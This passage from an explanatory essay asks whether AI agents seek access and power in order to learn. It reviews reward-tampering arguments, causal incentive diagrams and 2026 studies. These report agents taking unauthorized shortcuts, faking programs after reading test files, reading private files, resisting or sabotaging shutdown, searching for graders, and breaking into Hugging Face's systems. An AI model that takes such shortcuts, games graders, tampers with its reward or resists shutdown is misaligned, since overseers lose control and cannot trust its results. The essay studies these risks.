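Ordinary meta-RL training may give the agent little practice at gaining access or resources in order to learn, because the environment resets between the episodes of a trial. If the agent picks up a key in the first episode, the key is back in its original place in the next, but the agent remembers where to find it. Training therefore rewards learning where the key is, but it rewards keeping the key only within an episode. A password is an exception because it gives access and the agent can remember it across episodes.

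*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2021) proposes a more general measure of how useful a position is, called power. It is the optimal value of a state averaged over many possible goals, excluding the reward for the state itself and multiplied by a scaling factor. Power is calculated as if the agent knows its goal in each case, so it can exceed the value of opportunity. At the weed, the optimal values of the caterpillar's two tasks average 662.5, compared with 600 for a caterpillar that still has to find out which task it faces.

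### Paying to reach a vantage point

Trained agents can learn to give up reward for a better view. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (Zintgraf, Feng and colleagues, 2021) tested this in an environment called Treasure Mountain. The paper also introduced HyperX, the training method that Norman and Clune later compared with First-Explore.

The treasure is hidden in tall grass somewhere on a circle of radius 1, which has a mountain of radius 0.5 in the middle. The agent starts at the bottom of the circle and has a single episode of 100 steps, moving up to 0.1 in each direction at every step. It always sees its own coordinates, but it sees the treasure's coordinates only when it is within 0.1 of the mountain top.

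Every step within 0.1 of the treasure gives a reward of 10, and the treasure stays there, so the agent can go on collecting. A step elsewhere on or inside the circle gives −5. On the mountain, the reward is

−5.5 + distance from the top

so it falls from −5 at the foot to −5.5 at the summit.

The agent can walk around the circle until it finds the treasure, or climb the mountain to see where it is and then go straight there. Zintgraf and colleagues report that climbing gives the higher expected return. By a rough calculation from the distances, climbing first gets the agent to the treasure in about 18 steps on average, compared with about 27 for walking around the circle. Each step saved adds 15 to the return, because the agent gets 10 instead of −5. The nine steps saved therefore add about 135, while the extra penalties for being on the mountain total only about 2.

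Even so, most of the methods never learned to climb. In every run, VariBAD, Duan and colleagues' recurrent design, and a third method that was given the treasure's position during training learned to walk around the circle instead. Climbing only lowers the reward until the agent can interpret and remember the coordinates it sees at the top, which is the chicken-and-egg problem that Liu and colleagues described.

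HyperX learned to climb in all ten runs. During training it adds two bonuses, one for unfamiliar combinations of physical state and belief and one for places where the agent's model of the task predicts poorly, and gradually reduces both. At first, the agent explored the circle without stopping at the treasure. It then discovered the summit and stayed there because its poor predictions earned a high bonus, although its real reward fell. By the end of training, it climbed, saw where the treasure was and went directly to it. With only the prediction bonus, the agent learned to climb in seven runs out of ten. With only the novelty bonus, or with an ordinary bonus for unfamiliar positions, it learned to walk around the circle.

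Reaching the summit gives the agent only information, since there is nothing there to collect. In another of Zintgraf and colleagues' environments, gaining access also brings reward. Three goals lie in the corners of three connected rooms and give rewards of 1, 10 and 100 for each step the agent spends on them. The second goal becomes available only after the agent has reached the first, and the third only after it has reached the second. The agent can't see which goals are unlocked. An episode lasts 50 steps, so a single step on the third goal is worth more than a whole episode on the first.

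VariBAD learned to find the first goal and stay there. With a bonus for visiting unfamiliar positions, it went on to the second goal but no further. Only HyperX found the third goal, which is back in the middle room. The position bonus already counted that room as familiar, but HyperX's bonus counted it as new because the agent's belief had changed after it reached the second goal. This is weaker evidence than the Treasure Mountain result because each method was run only three times.

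In both environments, agents learn to seek access because it raises their return, as the theory predicts. But the designers of both chose rewards that made access worthwhile and trained the agents on a single family of tasks. The mountain task also included no one who owned the mountain or objected to the agent climbing it.

### Finding incentives in a diagram

The calculations above require knowing every reward and probability. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) developed tests that need only a diagram of what affects what, called a causal influence diagram. It has a node for the agent's decision, one or more for its reward (which they call utility), and others for relevant facts about the world. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second. An arrow into the decision means the agent sees that fact before choosing.

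The tests apply to diagrams with one decision, although that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. In the caterpillar's case, the plan it chooses determines whether the gate is unlocked, the state of the gate affects the reward, and so do the contents of the bush. Three different questions have different answers:

| Concept | Question | Test in the diagram | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
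| Value of information | Would seeing X before the decision help? | X gives evidence about the rewards the decision affects, beyond what the agent already sees | The bush |
| Value of control | Would being able to set X help? | A path of arrows leads from X to the reward, once useless observations are removed | The bush and the gate |
| Instrumental control incentive | Can the agent use its decision to gain reward through X? | A path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the reward | The gate |

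The value-of-information test depends on what else the agent can see, so removing one source of evidence can make another worth seeking. Everitt and colleagues describe a university that uses a program to predict applicants' grades. In their diagram, race affects which high school a student attends, and the school affects the grade. A program that sees the school has nothing to gain from knowing the student's race. If the university removes the school from the program's inputs, race becomes informative. Similarly, in the earlier programming example, an agent that lost access to the sample file would have more to gain from reading the grader's code.

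A quantity can have value of control even if the agent has no way to control it. An earlier paper on the same framework, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), quotes Shachter and Heckerman's definition of value of control as the most a decision-maker should pay a "hypothetical wizard" to control an uncertain quantity. If the path were open, the caterpillar should pay up to 2,245 for a wizard to fill the bush, but only 62.5 to see what is in it. The caterpillar cannot fill the bush itself, so it has no instrumental control incentive there.

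The formal definition of that incentive asks what would happen if the decision could affect X and nothing else. Let U be the total reward and X_d the value that X would take under decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for some d and under every optimal policy,

E[U with X set to X_d | what the agent sees] ≠ E[U | what the agent sees]

Everitt and colleagues apply this to a program that recommends posts and earns reward for clicks. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect later clicks, so the program has an incentive to influence those opinions. For example, emotional users might click more predictably. The researchers suggest instead rewarding the program for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing the opinions no longer affects the reward. This works only if the model predicts what the user would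 have clicked with their original opinions, excluding any effect of earlier posts.

Access that improves the agent's view also fits this framework. A proof in the paper uses the fact that controlling something can help either by changing the reward directly or by making an observation more useful. On Treasure Mountain, we can treat the agent's later choices as fixed and look only at its first decision. The decision to climb has a path to the reward through the agent's observations, because climbing affects what the agent sees, which affects where it goes and therefore its reward.

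A diagram shows only that an incentive is possible. The caterpillar's diagram looks the same whether the bush has a 10% or a 2% chance of food, but the key is worth 180 in one case and nothing in the other. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't compare the strengths of different incentives, that someone has to know the causes to draw the arrows, and that diagrams are poorly suited to causes that change over time.

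### When the source of the reward is hidden

A reinforcement learning agent's reward reaches it through some physical process, such as a sensor, a file or a person pressing a key. The agent may not know how that process works. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) argues that a sufficiently advanced agent would investigate the process and then take control of it.

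In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains the argument with an imaginary box that displays a number from 0 to 1 for how good the world is. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number, and the agent receives it as a reward. Cohen assumes the box is perfectly accurate, which removes the problem of measuring what people want. The agent starts with no model of the world, so it has to learn how its actions affect the number.

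The argument then runs as follows:

1. Everything the agent has observed fits two hypotheses. Its reward may equal the number on the box or the number the camera sees.
2. The agent can tell them apart by making the numbers differ, for example by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera.
3. The program reads the paper and the agent receives a reward of 1. This fits the camera hypothesis and contradicts the other.
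4. From then on, the agent can earn the most by keeping a 1 in front of the camera and preventing anyone from removing it.

Any other way of delivering the reward would have the same result. Cohen and colleagues write that the agent can never separate the message from what it is about, because no observation could refute the hypothesis that sending the reward is itself the goal. Even a penalty for covering the camera would have to reach the agent through the reward signal.

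A small calculation connects this to the value of information. Suppose the box shows 0.5, so the agent receives 0.5 per step, and that testing takes one step with no reward. If the camera hypothesis is true, the agent can then receive 1 per step forever, and if not, it goes back to 0.5. Let p be its probability for the camera hypothesis. Testing is worthwhile if

γ × (1 + p) > 1

For the test to be worth running, p has to be above about 5% with γ = 0.95, or about 1% with γ = 0.99. An agent that values the future highly should therefore run the test even if it thinks the camera hypothesis is unlikely. But this assumes that nobody punishes the agent for testing or stops it afterwards.

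After the test, the agent has reason to seek access and resources to protect the reward it already has, though they no longer help it to learn. Suppose it receives a reward of 1 per step with a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and there is a 1% chance after each step that someone shuts it down permanently. Its expected return is about 50, compared with 100 without that risk, so it should give up as much as half of the possible return to remove the risk.

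In an article in The Decoder, the researchers conclude that deploying a sufficiently advanced agent of this kind would likely be "incompatible with the continued survival of humanity". They reason that more energy and equipment could always make the reward slightly more secure, while people need some of the same resources to live. This conclusion goes much further than the claim that the agent would run the test, and it needs stronger assumptions.

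### What the argument assumes

Cohen and colleagues rely on six assumptions:

1. The agent forms hypotheses about its environment at least as well as people do.
2. It understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It doesn't start with a strong bias toward the goal its designers intended over the hypothesis about the physical signal.
4. A test that separates these hypotheses costs little under either of them.
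5. If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. An advanced agent can probably beat a weaker one in any contest that it is possible to win.

The experiments described earlier bear mainly on the second assumption. Meta-trained networks nearly match the Bayes-optimal agent on small tasks, while language-model agents often misjudge when a probe is worthwhile. Training could therefore plausibly move agents toward meeting the second assumption, but not every current agent meets it. The fifth assumption depends on what the agent can do. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?* notes that it fails for a program with a restricted set of actions, but that internet access could make many complex actions available.

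The third assumption is harder to judge. In meta-RL, the prior comes from the training tasks. If nothing in training separates the box from the camera, both hypotheses predict the same rewards, so training gives the agent no reason to prefer either. What the agent does when it can first cover the camera then depends on how the network happens to generalize.

Turner, who led the paper on power, raised a more basic objection in a 2022 essay, *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target*. During training, reward strengthens whatever behavior came before it, but the trained network won't necessarily try to get reward. A robot rewarded for cleaning might come to pursue clean floors and have no interest in covering its camera, even if it understood that doing so would produce more reward.

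Cohen has replied that the argument applies to any agent that uses reward to work out what counts as success and then pursues success, whatever its deeper motives. This answers part of the objection, but the cleaning robot doesn't use reward in that way. It already has a goal and uses its observations only to find better ways to achieve it.

The objection seems weaker for the memory-based agents described earlier, because they receive each reward as an input and training favors those that use it to work out what their current task rewards. It seems stronger for a language-model agent that gets its score only after the task is over. Turner's essay also includes a remark by Quintin Pope that an agent might want control over its reward even if it didn't value the reward itself, to stop further training from changing its goals.

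Cohen and colleagues discuss five ways to avoid the problem and raise concerns about each. A myopic agent considers only rewards in the near future. In the calculation above, the test stops being worthwhile for any p once γ is 0.5 or less, but so does almost every other investment in learning. An imitation learner copies what a person would do. A quantilizer picks at random from the better actions a person might plausibly take, without searching for the best one. A risk-averse agent avoids plans that might go badly. An agent that uses inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from human behavior instead of receiving it as a number.

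Another approach is to change what the agent treats as evidence. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* describes learning processes that the agent can't influence. The true reward function is then a fixed fact about the world, and learning about it resembles Bayesian updating. Such an agent would gain nothing by covering the camera, because that would only hide the evidence. In the paper's example of a process the agent can influence, a program asks a user for a secret password and earns reward when the user enters it correctly, so the program has a reason to tell the user the password.

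### Costs that the reward leaves out

Nothing in the theory of information gathering makes an agent consider whether it has permission. In the earlier programming example, reading the sample file to find the date format reduced the reward by 5%. If opening the grader's code also revealed the format but reduced the reward by only 3%, a Bayes-optimal agent would open the code, earning 0.97 instead of 0.95. If opening it without permission reduced the reward by another 3%, the agent would read the sample file instead.

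Harm to others works in the same way. Suppose that taking the key to the locked path reduces the caterpillar's reward by 50 and leaves a neighbor 1,000 worse off. The key is worth 180 to the caterpillar, so it gains 130 by taking it. In Everitt and colleagues' terms, no path leads from the neighbor's welfare to the caterpillar's reward, so the caterpillar has no incentive to harm the neighbor and no incentive to avoid harming it. Their redesigned recommender likewise has no incentive to manipulate the user's opinions or to avoid changing them by accident.

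A penalty for the harm changes the decision only if the agent expects to receive it. If the caterpillar loses the full 1,000 whenever someone notices, the chance of being noticed has to be above 13% for the expected penalty to outweigh a gain of 130. Even a penalty that is applied can be far too small. The extra penalties on Treasure Mountain total about 2, while the benefit of climbing is about 135, so a designer would have to make the penalties dozens of times larger to keep the agent off the mountain.

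Even when charged the full amount, the caterpillar should sometimes take the key. If taking the key always carries a charge of 1,000, the caterpillar should leave it alone when it knows only that the bush has a 10% chance of food. But if it uses the lookout first and sees food, the key is worth 2,425, and taking it still leaves a gain of 1,375. The charge also makes the lookout worth 137.5, more than twice its value when the path is open. To make the caterpillar leave the key alone whatever it learns, the designer has to set the charge above 2,375 or put the key out of reach.

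## Have language-model agents sought access in order to learn?

Opening a closed file looks the same whether an agent seeks information or resources. But the theory of information gathering predicts when an agent that seeks only information will not open it.

### What the theory predicts

In the earlier programming example, the agent's best guess at the grader's date format is right 70% of the time. Suppose that the right format earns 1 and that reading the grader's code settles the question at a cost of 0.1. Reading is then worth 0.3 before the cost, so the agent should do it. Changing one feature of the task can reverse the decision:

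| Change to the task | Value of reading the code | Cost | Should the agent read it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| The right format earns only 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.10 | No |
| Reading costs more | 0.30 | 0.40 | No |
| The agent's guess is right 95% of the time | 0.05 | 0.10 | No |
| The instructions name the format | 0 | 0.10 | No |
| The agent knows that dates don't affect its score | 0 | 0.10 | No |

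If agents seek access in order to learn, they should seek it more often when the stakes are higher and less often when they must give up more to get it. They should stop once they know the answer, and never start if the answer can't affect their reward.

An agent that wanted another team's computing credits would also respond to stakes and cost, but it would still want the credits after learning everything about its task. The clearest test is therefore to change only how much the agent knows.

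### Shortcuts in office tasks

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, come closest to testing these predictions. They gave ten language models seven office tasks in simulated computer systems, such as keeping a cloud service running on a tight budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team without approval. They wrote eight versions of each task, ran each version three times per model, and used a program to check whether the agent had taken the shortcut. Agents took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%.

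| Change to the task | Change in shortcut use (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Official procedure blocked | +15.7 |
| Shortcut permitted | +6.2 |
| Rule against the shortcut made vague | +4.8 |
| Success described as critical | 0.0 |
| Permitted shortcut made useless | −7.6 |

Agents took the shortcut more often when they needed it and less often when it was useless, as a reward-maximizing agent would. Raising the stakes had no effect, which may still be consistent with the theory. When the official procedure was open, agents completed 98.9% of the tasks, so the shortcut could raise their chance of success by only about one percentage point. Making success ten times as valuable would then add only about 0.1 to the shortcut's value, in units of the original reward. A better test would raise the stakes while the official procedure is blocked, which the study did not do.

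Most of the shortcuts gave agents resources or control, such as credits, a more powerful account, or a way to keep a machine running, but little information about their task. The vague rule left agents less sure of what they were allowed to do, but no version changed how sure they were of what would earn a reward. None of the other controlled studies described below varied agents' certainty about rewards either.

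The results also depend heavily on a few models and tasks. Two Gemini models account for 57 of the 86 cases, and three of the seven tasks account for 73. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took a shortcut. In repeat runs of the blocked versions of those three tasks, the Gemini models took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs. Either giving them an approved way to report the problem or reminding them of the policy reduced this to 4 of 18.

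### Reading the tests and searching for files

In *SysAdmin*, Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026) had seven models administer a simulated Linux server, with 2,800 tasks in total. An AI judge looked for power-seeking, which included acquiring unnecessary privileges and resisting shutdown. After correction against human judgments, rates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6% across models. A threat to terminate any agent that passed fewer than 70% of its tests did not raise the average rate. The judge flagged 1.0% of tasks with the threat alone and 2.0% without it.

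The judge flagged 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1.0% of those with five or fewer. Agents may seek more power when ordinary methods fail, but longer tasks also give them more opportunities to do something the judge would flag. If the chance were the same on every turn, going from four turns to 18 would raise a rate of 1.0% to about 4.4%, roughly half the observed figure. Azarm and colleagues also attribute some of the flagged behavior to hallucination. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had the highest rate, sometimes started the next task on its list without being asked and made up the instructions.

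One case, counted separately as cheating on tests, fits the information-gathering account better. GPT-5 mini could not build a piece of database software, so it read the test file to learn what the test would check, then wrote a fake program that gave the expected answers. It did not have to gain any new access, because agents could already read every file on the server. Grok 4 Fast had the same opportunity but never opened the test files in 1,576 commands, and it usually gave up on difficult tasks after four or five turns.

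Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, studied agents that go beyond what a user has asked them to do. They ran four models on 286 simulated tasks under several settings and found unauthorized actions in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. In one run, a user asked Gemini 3.8 Flash to find a quarterly target in its workspace. The agent searched outside the workspace, read a private finance file, and was still looking when it ran out of steps. It was clearly seeking information, but a single run can't show whether it weighed the value of the information against the downsides of getting it.

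Agents that consulted the user before finishing a task acted without authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. The theory would predict this difference if asking were an easier way to get the same information. But the simulated user also refused any unauthorized action that an agent proposed, and the agents that asked may have been more cautious to begin with.

Zhang and colleagues also compared 91 pairs of tasks that differed in whether the unauthorized action would directly harm someone's safety or privacy. Agents took the action in 17.9% of runs when it would cause such harm and in 20.8% when it would not, a difference that could be due to chance. An agent whose reward left out such harm would behave this way. Some of the other tasks had vague or ambiguous instructions, but the study did not use controlled pairs to compare them with tasks that had clear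 instructions.

### Before and after reinforcement learning

If reinforcement learning teaches agents to seek access, they should seek it more often after that training. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026) tested 16 successive versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open model, on 76 written scenarios. An AI judge decided whether each answer showed behavior such as evading shutdown, hacking or deception. The rate of such behavior was 25.0% after training on example answers, 38.2% after training on preferences between answers, and 46.1% at step 200 of reinforcement learning, before falling to 11.8% in the final version. In a larger model from the same family, the rate fell from 35.5% before reinforcement learning to 22.4% after it.

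The result is evidence against the claim that more reinforcement learning always produces more of this behavior. It is weaker evidence about whether models seek access, because the models only described what they would do. A second AI judge agreed with the first on 69% of answers on average, and on only 55% at the peak. The researchers also cut off each response at 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), which could have lowered the later rates if the later versions reasoned longer before answering. The training rewarded correct solutions to problems such as mathematics and programming exercises, where access to anything else is seldom useful.

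OpenAI's *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that during part of the reinforcement learning of o3, before any safety training, the model increasingly reasoned about how a grader would score its work. It also searched its environment more often for a grader it assumed was there. The model reasoned more about oversight even in tasks where its reasoning stayed about the same length, so longer reasoning did not explain the change.

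One of these experiments resembles a test of whether the answer could affect the model's choices. The model took a quiz and learned that scoring above a threshold would prevent its deployment. As training went on, it reasoned more and more about being evaluated. This reasoning did not increase in another version, where scoring below the threshold would prevent deployment, possibly because a high score then served both aims, doing well on the quiz and being deployed, and the model did not need to work out which one mattered. But the experiment measured what the model wrote in its reasoning and did not offer it access to anything. The result was also reported by the model's own developer.

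*A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a simpler test of versions of the same model, in which a direct instruction conflicted with a hint about which answer would earn reward. The version from late in reinforcement learning followed the hint more often than an earlier version did. It did so even when the hint was in an obscure programming language that took a great deal of reasoning to decode, so the model would put considerable effort into learning which answer would earn reward.

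### Rival explanations

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the independent investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) judged that the agents were mainly trying to understand how a program scored their work. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, the investigators had six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI, including an agent that had taken part, to analyze the records.

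A Bayesian would say that these agents, like GPT-5 mini, did not know what would earn reward and tried to find out. But training may have rewarded agents for exploiting graders so often that they now look for a grader out of habit. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR, which evaluates AI systems, wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether particular reinforcement learning runs reinforced the behavior. Meta-RL also works by reinforcing useful behavior, so the two explanations overlap. The difference is that an agent acting out of habit would keep looking even when there was nothing left to learn. Cotra told Axios that the agents kept studying the scorer after they had found the answers to their test. This fits a habit, but it also fits information gathering, because the agents still didn't know how the scorer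 would treat those answers.

Another possibility is that the agents imitated human hackers. Language models learn from text that includes accounts of people investigating and breaking into computer systems, and an agent could follow that pattern without estimating what the information is worth. OLMo's 25.0% rate before any reinforcement learning shows that a model can at least describe such behavior without that training. Imitation alone doesn't explain why o3 searched for graders more often as reinforcement learning went on, although that training could have strengthened a pattern it had already learned from text.

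The prompt may also account for some cases. The agents in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test of hacking skill, so breaking into software was part of their assignment. *SchemeArena (2026)* found that giving an agent an explicit long-term goal raised the rate of scheming, or covertly working against the people in charge, to between 74% and 81% in four older models. Adding pressure raised the rate only a little more. *Lessons from a Chimp (2025)* describes agents that sometimes altered the board in a chess game, especially after being told they could not win by normal play, and others that sabotaged a command to shut down. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a later analysis that attributes much of the shutdown behavior to ambiguous instructions. But agents don't need a prompt about hacking to exceed their authority, since they also did so in ordinary office tasks.

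Finally, agents may influence one another. Wijk and colleagues report that about 1,200 agents were in contact during the incident and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed a general inclination to help their peers, and some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. An agent that maximized only its own reward would have no reason to take that risk. An agent that does take it resembles the caterpillar whose trip to the bush benefits its siblings more than itself, but only if the agent counts the others' rewards as well as its own.

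### When the agent's belief is wrong

An agent can choose the best action given its beliefs even when those beliefs are false. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had reached their answers. If the agents were confident of this, studying the scorer could have seemed far more useful to them than it was.

In the toy environment, the late version of the model sometimes followed the hint even after being told that people would review its reasoning if it did. The model may have failed to respond to the penalty, or it may have doubted that a review would happen. Suppose that following the hint gains 1 and getting caught loses 2. A model that expects a review 99% of the time should obey the instruction, since the expected penalty of 1.98 exceeds the gain, while one that expects a review only 10% of the time should follow the hint, since the expected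 penalty is 0.2. In some runs, the model did conclude that the threat was a bluff. But if researchers infer the belief only from the behavior it is supposed to explain, they can make almost any action look optimal, and so consistent with the theory.

To test the Bayesian explanation, researchers would need to know the agent's beliefs, and the penalty it faces for looking, before it acts. Ding and colleagues' game with three boxes, described earlier, comes close because the prompt can state both the probabilities and the penalty. A similar experiment could tell the agent how likely each date format is and deduct 0.2 from its reward for opening the grader's code. An agent seeking information should open the code when the probabilities are 70% and 30%, and leave it closed when they are 90% and 10%. An agent that reads graders out of habit would open it equally often in both cases.
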